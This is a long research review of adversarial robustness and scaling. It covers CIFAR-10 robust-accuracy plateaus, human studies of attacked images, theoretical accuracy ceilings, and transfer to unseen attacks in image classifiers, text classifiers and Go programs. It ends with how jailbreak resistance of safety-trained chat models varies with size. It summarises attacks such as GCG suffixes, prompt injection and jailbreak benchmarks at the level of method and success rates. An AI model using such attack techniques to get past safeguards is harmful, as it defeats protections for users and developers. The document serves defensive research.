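At least one missing result is higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a vision transformer with 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% accuracy on clean images. It had 302 million parameters, fewer than the record WideResNet, and trained on 50 million different generated images instead of 300 million. Its images had a slightly worse FID. The transformer probably used more compute, though, because both networks trained for 10,000 passes of 50,000 images and it takes about one and a half times as many operations per image, judging by the paper's counts for a smaller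 transformer. Its score also hasn't had the kind of outside scrutiny that lowered MeanSparse's.

If the result holds up, the fitted constants are specific to WideResNets and don't apply to CIFAR-10 in general. For a WideResNet with the transformer's size, data and image quality, Approach 2 predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD, or 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer did about three points better, and its extra compute explains only a small part of the difference. One network isn't enough to tell whether transformers have a higher plateau or only approach the same one sooner.

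The transformers became more robust with both size and training. Making the network 3.5 times as large raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training the smaller network three times as long raised it to 72.52%. Combining the larger network with five times the training raised it to 74.97%. Additional training helped at least as much as additional size, which fits the advice to increase the two together.

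Some of the remaining errors occur even without an attack. An image that a network misclassifies when clean also counts as an error under attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. The scaling laws predict a loss that combines clean and attacked performance, so they don't separate errors on clean images from the ones that attacks cause.

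### Laws for other datasets

Both CIFAR-10 laws come from one small dataset and one type of network. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest fitting a law for vision transformers on ImageNet next. Until someone does, there is no reason to expect a plateau of 90% on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, Wu and colleagues' transformer reached only 44.07% under the same limit of 8/255.

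The closest later studies measured other kinds of robustness, and their trends also break down when extrapolated. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to results on random changes and unusual images, where attack success fell from near 50% for a small ResNet to below 15% for the largest DINOv2 model. If continued, the line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then goes negative, which is impossible for a success rate. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy on subsets of CIFAR-10. The best certified network they cite, which was trained with a million extra generated images, reached 78.1%. Five more doublings at the original rate would take it past 100%, so this trend must flatten too, and it had already begun to flatten in their own experiments with generated images.

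## Why do the fitted laws level off near 90%, and is that limit real?

The fitted curves alone can't establish that robust accuracy has a limit near 90%, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a separate reason why some attacked images might be impossible to classify. They found that the attack sometimes makes a picture of one thing look like another. People also get many of these pictures wrong, and the estimated human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the plateau. Other researchers have estimated the limit from the data itself, with results for CIFAR-10 ranging from 67% to 100%.

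### Asking people to label the attacked images

The record network misclassified 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, was a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

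On average, the human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding the raters' average of about 1,675 correct answers gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four human raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. A single rater had to be confident because people who guess are sometimes right. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. One of these "deceptive" images started as a cat and came to look like a bird. The other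 invalid images were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. Both figures were bound to rise because the researchers removed only images that the network had misclassified, and they used the raters' own answers to choose which ones. So the 96.46% is not independent evidence that people do well on valid images.

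The study does show that the usual threat model is flawed, because a change of at most 8/255 is supposed to leave the right answer the same, and for some images it doesn't. But these invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points between the network's accuracy and 100%. The other 19 points are failures on images that at least one rater could recognise.

### Does human accuracy confirm the plateau?

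The scaling law's figure of 89.8% is close to the human study's 90.46%. This match is weaker evidence for a real limit than it looks, though Bartoldson and colleagues treat it as support.

A network that classified every valid image correctly and every invalid one incorrectly would score 92.73%, so invalid images alone would not put the limit at 90%. The human estimate is lower because the average rater also misclassified about 330 valid images, partly offset by about 100 correct answers on invalid ones.

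People also made many mistakes that the attack did not cause. The reported 25% drop implies that the raters labelled only 85% to 89% of the clean versions correctly, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. That is 300 to 400 errors, or 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of estimated human error. The study used unusually hard images, and the record network had misclassified about 630 of them before any attack. A better network would not necessarily find tiny photographs as hard as people do, since the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

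The 90.46% also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack searched for changes that fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying the figures indicate how visible the correct class remains. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly, so the same calculation gives it 85.31%, more than 11 points above the record network. That doesn't make GPT-4 more robust, because the attack didn't target it. An attack aimed at people would presumably lower their score too.

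Nobody checked whether people could label attacked versions of the 7,371 images that the network got right. If people got 5% of those wrong, the estimate of human accuracy would fall to about 87%.

There were also few raters, and they were far from typical. They knew how these attacks work, and their web page showed a running score, so they could improve with practice. But researchers who suspect that some images are unreadable may also give up on them sooner. The team put some of the images in a public online quiz so others could add to the estimate.

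The scaling laws don't give a single limit to compare with the human result. The 89.8% figure comes from one formula and is calculated by assuming perfect training images, an assumption with no counterpart in the human study. The agreement between the two near 90% may well be a coincidence.

A better argument connects invalid images to the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that images made to attack robust networks fool people more easily than images made to attack ordinary ones. Faint noise that people ignore is enough to fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust network has to change what the picture seems to show. As networks improve, invalid images could therefore make up more of their remaining failures. No network is close to 90%, so we don't know whether invalid images would make up nearly all the failures at that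 level.

### Why a perfect classifier could exist

A network may still be able to classify an image correctly when the image fools people. If the original photograph shows a horse, the benchmark's correct answer stays "horse" however much the attacked version resembles a dog. A network could score perfectly on that photograph by answering "horse" for every image within 8/255 of it. A perfect score across photographs is impossible only if one of those images is also within 8/255 of a photograph of something else, such as a dog, because an attacker could then turn both photographs into the same image, and no single answer would be right for both.

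*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) looked for such overlaps. Two photographs can overlap only if they are within 16/255 of each other. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images with different labels are about 54/255 apart, so at least one pixel value differs by that much. Every test image is at least that far from every training image with a different label. Three other image collections were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

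Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated like this, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10's training images, any attacked image is at most 8/255 from its original and at least 46/255 (54 minus 8) from any image of another class, so the classifier always labels it correctly.

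However, this classifier would need a complete set of the images in each class to work on new photographs. If it had only the training images, a new photograph of a horse might be as far from every horse in the training set as from every dog. So the proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn one from examples.

Yang and colleagues also point out that separation in a finite dataset doesn't guarantee separation among all possible photographs. If the distance between classes shrank as slowly as the distance to the nearest training image, which Prach and Lampert measured, the dataset would need about 6 × 10^14 times as many images before the closest pair from different classes came within 16/255. A sample as sparse as 50,000 images could therefore look well separated even if the classes overlap.

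### Calculating a ceiling from overlaps

If some classes do overlap, the best possible accuracy depends on how many images are affected. Suppose a test set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and an attacker could make the two images identical in each of 20 separate cat–dog pairs. Any classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong, so its error is at least 20 out of 200, or 10%.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, made this argument exact for any two equally common classes. They match the members of one class with those of the other as cheaply as possible. A match costs 0 if the attacker can make the two images identical and 1 otherwise. If C is the average cost of the best matching, then

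lowest possible error = (1 − C)/2

In the example, 80 of the 100 matches cost 1, so C is 0.8 and the lowest possible error is 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this error but don't show how to train it.

They applied the method to two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses. When the threat model limits the largest change to any pixel value, as the standard benchmark does, the lowest possible error was almost always zero. It became large only when the limit reached half the full range of pixel values, which lets an attacker turn any two images into the same grey image. When the threat model instead limits Euclidean distance, the lowest possible error rose above zero once the limit was large enough, but the robustly trained networks had higher error than this minimum.

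With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy depends on more than which pairs of images an attacker can make identical. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely images from three classes. The best possible accuracy is one half if the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, and one third if the attacker can make all three identical. Dai and colleagues calculated the optimum for real datasets and found that trained networks fall much further short of it when there are many classes than when there are two.

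These bounds concern the share of images misclassified, whereas the irreducible error in the scaling laws is a constant in a loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. Such a bound for the loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used would check their fitted constant much more directly than the human study does.

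### A ceiling that a network has already passed

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a far more pessimistic result in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve when some inputs could belong to more than one class. For example, a blurred photograph that looks like a cat might show the back of a dog. Requiring robustness raises this error because each image's label must also apply to nearby images, and these labels conflict near the boundary between classes. In one artificial dataset, spreading the labels this way raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

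For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy when each pixel value may change by at most 2/255. But the record network scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a limit four times as large. Any image that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255, so the network appears to exceed the bound. An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the 67.49% ceiling could still hold. But it is very unlikely that AutoAttack missed errors on more than 6% of the test images, all of them within a quarter of the distance it was allowed to search.

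The weak point is probably the estimate of how the classes are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which replaces each known image with a small cloud of probability and adds the clouds together. Each image has 3,072 numbers and each class has only a few thousand images, so the overlap between classes depends heavily on the width chosen for the clouds. The calculation can easily produce an overlap that real photographs don't have.

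They anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated, and reply that people gave conflicting labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10's images in a relabelling project called CIFAR-10H. But an ordinary network can predict nearly all of the original labels on clean test images, so most of the disagreement must be about images whose benchmark label is still predictable. The disagreement therefore can't by itself justify a ceiling near 67%.

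| | Evidence | Largest allowed change | Implied ceiling for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | distances between the images in the dataset | 8/255 | 100% on those images |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | best matching of cats with horses | 8/255 and well beyond | 100% on those images |
| Zhang and Sun | estimated distribution of each class | 2/255 | 67.49% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, Approach 2 | slowing improvement across trained networks | 8/255 | 90% with perfect training images |
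| Bartoldson and colleagues, human study | people's labels for images that fooled one network | 8/255 | 90.46% |

The results disagree mainly because they measure different things. The two ceilings of 100% apply to existing images and to a classifier that may not be learnable. Zhang and Sun try to include images that nobody has collected, so they have to guess where those images lie. The scaling law describes what one training method achieves on new images, and could level off below 100% even if a perfect classifier exists. The human study tests whether an attacked picture still looks like its label, which is unrelated to whether two classes overlap in the dataset.

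### What could cause a plateau

A plateau could come from a flaw in the benchmark. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, "dog" is a sensible answer, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The invalid images show that this already happens. The same flaw can affect training, because training attacks are also limited only by the size of the change. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the ten-step attack used in training makes a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, yet the network is still trained to label it "horse". Removing such images from training might improve the network itself as well as its score.

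The plateau could also be a limit of the method, in which case better networks, training data or algorithms would raise it. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Better training images raise the predicted plateau, and Wu, Song and colleagues' vision transformer beat the formula's prediction for WideResNets. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were much more robust on their training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for some methods.

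The limit could also come from the task itself, if real photographs of different classes lie within 16/255 of each other often enough. No network or dataset could then remove it. CIFAR-10 contains no such pairs, but the deceptive images are a reason to take the possibility seriously. If a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into a convincing dog, a real photograph of a dog might lie close to the result. However, an image can look like a dog to a few raters even if no camera would ever produce it.

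More than one of these explanations may be right. At present, the method is the main obstacle, because nearly three-quarters of the record network's failures are on valid images. It's much less clear what would keep a network that had reached 90% from improving further.

The simplest way to rule out a limit at 90% would be to train a network that scores, say, 95% on the existing benchmark and keeps that score under attacks tailored to it. This would show that neither invalid images nor overlapping classes limit robust accuracy to 90%. Failing to train such a network would be weaker evidence that the limit is real, since the training method might be the problem.

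An easier test would be to fit the scaling laws again with perturbations limited to 4/255. Invalid images and overlaps should both be much rarer with smaller changes, so the plateau should move close to 100% if either is the cause. If it stayed well below 100%, the method would be the more likely explanation. To distinguish overlaps from invalid images, researchers could use an image generator to search for realistic pictures of different classes within 16/255 of each other. Finding many would suggest that the task itself limits accuracy.

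The human study also needs repeating with people from outside the team. They should label both the images that the network got right and those it got wrong, mixed with clean images and images altered by random noise of the same size as the attack. Attacking several networks would show whether the same photographs become invalid each time. If they do, the problem comes mostly from those photographs and the size of the allowed change, rather than from the network.

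### Ten per cent under attack

Suppose a website uses an image classifier to block forbidden pictures, and its robust accuracy has levelled off at 90%. One picture in ten can then get past the filter with some small change. This is much worse than random errors on 10% of ordinary pictures, because an attacker can look for the failures. An attacker with a copy of the model can test pictures in private and upload only those that work, so the error rate on the uploaded pictures is close to 100%. Someone with 20 suitable pictures has about an 88% chance that at least one will get through.

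Extra filters also help less against an attacker than against random errors. If three filters each made independent random errors 10% of the time, all three would miss the same picture only once in a thousand. But an attacker can search for a change that fools all three at once, so we can't multiply the error rates.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) discusses probabilistic robustness, a weaker standard that allows a small share of the possible changes to an input to cause errors, and notes that this is often sufficient in practice. That is reasonable for camera noise or bad weather, but not for an attacker who can search for the changes that cause errors.

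Robustness of 90% would still be useful against an attacker who needs a classifier to misread one particular photograph. That attacker would fail nine times out of ten, provided the test attack was strong enough to find nearly all the classifier's weaknesses.

The harm also depends on which images make up the remaining 10%. The filter has failed if people can still see the forbidden content in an image that gets past it, but the attacker gains little if the picture had to be changed until it no longer looked forbidden. Attackers could also use invalid images to mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that more robust networks make this easier, because even simple attacks on them can produce images that fool humans.

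These percentages don't apply to language models. Attack success against Howe and colleagues' text classifiers fell below 5% with no plateau in the range measured, but the attacker could only add to the end of a text. The original words stayed readable, so the attack was much less likely to change the right answer. The results also don't rule out a plateau at a lower rate. With 500 validation examples, a 1% success rate is about five texts, too few to reliably distinguish a plateau from a continuing decline.

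## Does trained robustness carry over to attacks left out of training?

Developers rarely know in advance which attacks their model will face. Adversarial training uses one search method to find failures, so it can miss failures that a better search would find. Attackers can also use attacks outside the threat model, for instance by adding text to the start of an email when all the training attacks added it to the end. If adversarial training protected only against the attacks used in it, a larger model would resist those attacks better but be little safer against new ones.

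### From a strong attack to a weaker one, and back

Howe and colleagues attacked their GCG-trained classifiers with BEAST, which adds 25 tokens instead of GCG's ten. Training against GCG protected models of every size against BEAST. The protection grew in proportion to robustness against GCG, with no sign of levelling off, and model size did not affect how well it transferred.

BEAST is a fairly easy test, though. With this study's settings, it tries roughly 1,200 strings per text, while the 64-step GCG attack used at the end of training tries about 8,200. BEAST also doesn't use the model's gradients. It isn't very surprising that a model trained to resist the more thorough search also resists the weaker one.

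Transfer from RandomToken to GCG is much harder. The two attacks work under the same limits, and at the start of training both try about 1,000 strings per text, but RandomToken picks its strings at random. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on RandomToken and tested them with GCG, attack success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less.

Howe and colleagues suspect that models trained on RandomToken learn simply that odd text may appear at the end of the input, which is enough to help a small model that GCG fools almost every time. GCG fooled larger models less often to begin with, and improving on that may require examples of more sophisticated attacks. No experiment tests this explanation. The small models also had much more room to improve, so the result doesn't mean that they ended up more robust than the large ones.

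In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, GCG's success rate never fell to the 10% target against models of any size trained on RandomToken. Its lowest success rates were 15% to 35%. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen a similar failure in image networks. Networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness against a longer search within the same limits.

Canale recommends using different families of attacks for training and testing, so that the result measures the resources needed for safety and not just for passing a particular test. The exponent of 0.60 comes from training and testing on GCG, so by that standard it is weak evidence about the resources needed to resist unseen attacks.

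### Moving the string inside the prompt

In another test, Howe and colleagues kept GCG as the attack but changed where it inserted its ten tokens. The classifiers had trained only on attack strings at the end of the text. An "infix" attack inserts the string 90% of the way through, so about 20 tokens of a 200-token email follow it.

Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness against the infix attack, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. Against the original attack, models of all sizes had improved at similar rates, and large models only kept any initial advantage. The training schedule doesn't easily explain why small models did worse against the infix attack, because by the end they had also trained against 64-step attacks.

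The model size needed for robustness to transfer to an attack left out of training seems to depend on the task. On Spam, robustness transferred to the infix attack even in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and in Pythia models of about that size. On Harmless, a much harder task, it did not transfer in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

When the attack string moved to the front of the text, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size. This result comes from a single random seed because the attack takes much more compute. A language model can reuse its calculations for the text before a change, but it must recalculate everything when the change is at the front.

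In a model like Pythia, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which may help explain the results. A string at the end therefore doesn't affect how the model processes the email, and training may only have to teach the model to discount the string when it produces its answer. An infix string can disrupt processing of the last tenth of the email, and a string at the front can disrupt processing of all of it. If this is right, the prefix attack differs from the training attack much more than the infix attack does, even though both add ten tokens. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

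### Other kinds of change to an image

Image classifiers allow a more exact version of the same test. Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ attacks, which could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 4/255. They then tested the networks against ℓ2 attacks, where the Euclidean distance from the original image is at most 2, and ℓ1 attacks, where the sizes of all the changes add up to at most 75.

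These limits allow very different attacks. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ∞ attacker can make tiny changes that add up to about 2,360. The ℓ1 attacker is limited to about 3% of that total but can concentrate it in a few pixels, for example by turning 25 of them from black to white. Training only on faint changes spread across the picture doesn't expose a network to such large changes in individual pixels.

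The table gives robust accuracy for small and large networks after 50 passes through the training data. A network's "stem" is its first stage. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem uses several layers to process the image in small overlapping windows.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ∞ (used in training) | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, patch stem | 28.6 million | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
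| ConvNeXt, patch stem | 88.6 million | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 28.6 million | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 88.8 million | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
| Vision transformer, patch stem | 22.1 million | 39.2% | 37.3% | 16.2% |
| Vision transformer, patch stem | 86.6 million | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| Vision transformer, convolutional stem | 22.8 million | 44.0% | 47.1% | 25.9% |
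| Vision transformer, convolutional stem | 87.1 million | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

The three limits aren't equally hard to withstand, so percentages in different columns aren't directly comparable. Within each column, the larger network always did better, but the gains varied widely. Tripling the size of ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem added 6.9 points against the attack used in training, 2.3 against ℓ2 attacks and almost nothing against ℓ1 attacks. A similar increase in the size of the vision transformer added 8.6, 7.3 and 5.3 points against the same three attacks.

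Replacing ConvNeXt's patch stem with a convolutional one improved its robustness to attacks left out of training about as much as tripling its size. The small ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem nearly matched the large one with a patch stem against ℓ2 attacks and slightly beat it against ℓ1 attacks. The convolutional stem raised the small network's score against the attack used in training by only one point. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem affects transfer so much.

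Robustness to the trained attack can be a poor guide to robustness in general. Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet and a small vision transformer that another group had trained. The two were almost equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks, at 35.5% and 36.6%, but against ℓ1 attacks the ResNet scored 3.9% and the transformer 21.8%. Training choices can also raise robustness to the trained attack while lowering robustness to others. Heavily distorting the training images raised the small patch-stem ConvNeXt's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 4.9 points but lowered its scores on the two kinds of attack left out of training by about four points each.

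Robustness carried over better when attacks made the same kind of change as in training, but a larger one. A large ConvNeXt trained at 4/255 had 56.1% robust accuracy at that limit and 30.4% at 8/255. A version briefly trained further at 8/255 reached only 33.2% at the larger limit.

A developer could also train a network against several kinds of change at once. Singh and colleagues note that this tends to leave the network less robust to each kind than training against that kind alone would.

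### Go programs that had trained against known attacks

The image and text experiments fix the test attack in advance. An attacker who can study the defended model has an advantage, and experiments on the board game Go show how large it can be. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates and then loses. People can learn this "cyclic attack", and novices can defend against it once someone has explained it.

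KataGo learns by playing against itself. After the attack became known, its developer began starting a small fraction of these games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that a network trained this way never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then continued training the adversary against the defended network, using 8% as much compute as the defence. Its strategy changed only slightly, but its win rate rose to 92%.

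KataGo's developer added positions from newer attacks to its training, but Tseng and colleagues found another cyclic attack that beat a network from May 2024 in 56% of games. KataGo was using 65,536 steps of search per move in those games, and it needs only 64 for superhuman play. They also found a quite different attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

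To test whether the developer had included too few attacks, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat the current network and then training the network to beat that adversary. Each defended network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, and it usually beat the earlier ones too. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final network at 65,536 search steps. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate networks, won 81% at 512 steps after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network.

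The defence did make attacks harder. That separate adversary won only 4% of its games when the network used 4,096 search steps, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended network at the same setting. But nearly all the new attacks that worked reliably were still cyclic. They differed in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. The networks had learned to handle particular versions of the cyclic attack, but not cyclic attacks in general.

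Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had trained against a different kind of network, beat it in 2.5% of games without further training. Architecture strongly affected transfer in the image experiments, but changing it did not remove the weakness in Go.

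These experiments show that a program can be far better than people at a task and still fail to extend a defence to close variants of an attack. Go should be one of the easier settings for defence, because an attacker can only make legal moves. None of the experiments compares Go networks of different sizes, so they can't show whether larger ones would generalise better.

The same gap between known and adapting attackers appears in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to them. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported success rates near zero.

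### Finding enough different attacks

Tseng and colleagues see some hope for adversarial training. Defending against any fixed attack took far less compute than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, the search for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough varied attacks, but this would require much faster ways of finding them.

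*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar problem. Gemini is Google's family of language models, and an indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email. The report warns that a model trained on handwritten attacks may fail against new ones even in the same scenario, because people write too few kinds of attack. Google's developers therefore generated attacks across many more scenarios for adversarial training, and report that the protection generalised better.

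More varied training could give a small model some of the robustness that a large one gets from its size. Small Pythia classifiers might resist infix attacks well if their training included attack strings in the middle of the text. Training with strings at the front would also be a much more direct way to counter the prefix attack than building a larger model. But developers can do this only for weaknesses they know about. Larger size, where it helps, gives some protection against attacks that nobody thought to include in training.

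So far, that advantage has extended only to attacks similar to the one used in training. In text classifiers, it held when the adversarial string was moved slightly inward from the end of the input, but not when it was moved to the front. In image classifiers, it depended heavily on the architecture. Howe and colleagues suggest that generalisation to new threat models improves with scale, and that attacks less similar to the training attack require larger models. If so, a model well above 11.6 billion parameters might resist prefix attacks after training only on suffixes. No model in the study did, so there is no trend from which to estimate the size required.

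A more informative experiment would train models of every size on the same schedule, with attack strings in several positions, and test them with strings in a position left out of training. Researchers could then measure the compute needed to bring the unseen attack's success rate below 10%, as Canale did for the trained attack. Small models might need only somewhat more training than large ones. But if the attack's success rate on small models levelled off above 10%, as seems to happen with some of them against infix attacks, more of the same training would not be enough, and a developer would need either a larger model or a wider range of attacks in training.

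## Do chat models become harder to jailbreak with size once they are safety-trained?

A chat model faces a wider range of attacks than the classifiers and Go programs discussed so far, because a user can type anything. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that makes the model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Howe and colleagues found that among safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models, larger ones resisted the GCG attack better on the StrongREJECT benchmark, but other studies disagree about whether size helps in general. The benefit of size is clearest against attacks that take a lot of computation. Changes in training at a fixed size have often made more difference than changes in size.

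### Learning from human attacks

Safety training resembles adversarial training because both collect inputs that make a model fail and teach it a better response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with its early chat models. Crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things, a practice known as red teaming. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. A second network, called a preference model, learned from these choices to score replies for harmlessness. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model so that its replies scored higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

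The procedure does not search for worst-case attacks on the model being trained. Anthropic's preference models learned harmlessness from workers' attacks on a different model, which had 52 billion parameters and only a prompt to make it behave well. If no worker found a particular weakness in that model, the training data contained no example of it.

It's also less clear what counts as a failure. A jailbreak has no limit like the 8/255 for images, and it succeeds only if someone judges the reply harmful. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

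*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also notes that training against jailbreaks restricts what a model will output for any input, whereas standard adversarial training teaches it to keep its output steady when its input changes slightly.

### Anthropic's models from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters

Ganguli and colleagues tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four versions each. In all, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they were talking to. The plain version was given one example conversation to show it how to act as an assistant, and the prompted version was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection sampling version generated 16 replies each time and showed the worker the two that a preference model rated least harmful. The fourth version was trained with RLHF.

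Workers rated the success of each of their own attacks from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every reply, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation as a second measure of success.

The preference model's scores showed the RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew, but showed no trend for the other three versions. Rejection sampling gave the most protection at every size, though often by making the assistant evasive. RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters. The workers' own ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size.

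RLHF trained the models to raise the same kind of score that the researchers used to test them, which weakens the RLHF result. A larger model might be better at producing replies that the preference model scores highly without being much harder for a person to attack. The workers' ratings avoid this problem, but they are noisy enough to hide a modest trend.

The 2.7-billion- and 52-billion-parameter chat models each learned from a preference model of their own size, so better grading by the larger preference model could account for some of the improvement. Rejection sampling used the same preference models and showed no trend with size, which counts against this explanation, but it already gave strong protection at the smallest size and so had less room to improve.

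### HarmBench from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare attacks and defences on the same harmful requests. A classifier decides whether a reply carries out the request or clearly tries to. For example, a reply containing malicious software counts as a successful attack even if the code doesn't work. This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability. The attack success rate covers all the requests, including any that the model would have carried out without an attack.

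Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness across six model families, four attack methods and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only Llama 2 Chat and Qwen Chat include a model of around 70 billion parameters, and the other four families stop at 13 billion. The table gives attack success rates on 200 self-contained requests. PAIR, one of the attacks, uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target's earlier replies.

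| Model | Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 34.5% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13 billion | 28.0% | 15.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 billion | 36.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 7 billion | 79.5% | 58.0% | 28.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 14 billion | 83.5% | 51.5% | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 72 billion | not tested | 54.5% | 42.2% | 8.5% |

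Neither the Llama 2 Chat nor the Qwen family became steadily harder to attack as it grew, and human-written jailbreaks worked better on the larger Qwen models. Some of the other differences are probably due to chance. With 200 requests, chance could easily produce an eight-point gap like the one between the two larger Llama models under GCG. Human-written jailbreaks almost never worked on Llama 2 Chat at any size, so those results can't show whether size helps.

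Requests for copyrighted text were an exception to the general result, because the largest models failed more often on them. With no attack, Qwen Chat produced copyrighted text for 4% of these requests at 7 billion parameters and 26% at 72 billion. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text. The test counts a reply as a failure only if it contains the actual text, so a small model can look safer because it has memorized less.

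The differences between families were much larger. At 13 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 28% of the self-contained requests against Llama 2 Chat and 87% against Vicuna, another chat model. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. That seems likely, but the families differ in many ways besides safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison which differences are responsible.

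### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies partly agree. Reports from Anthropic's crowdworkers showed no clear trend with model size, and HarmBench also found none when it judged each attack as a success or a failure. RLHF models improved with size only on the preference model's scores.

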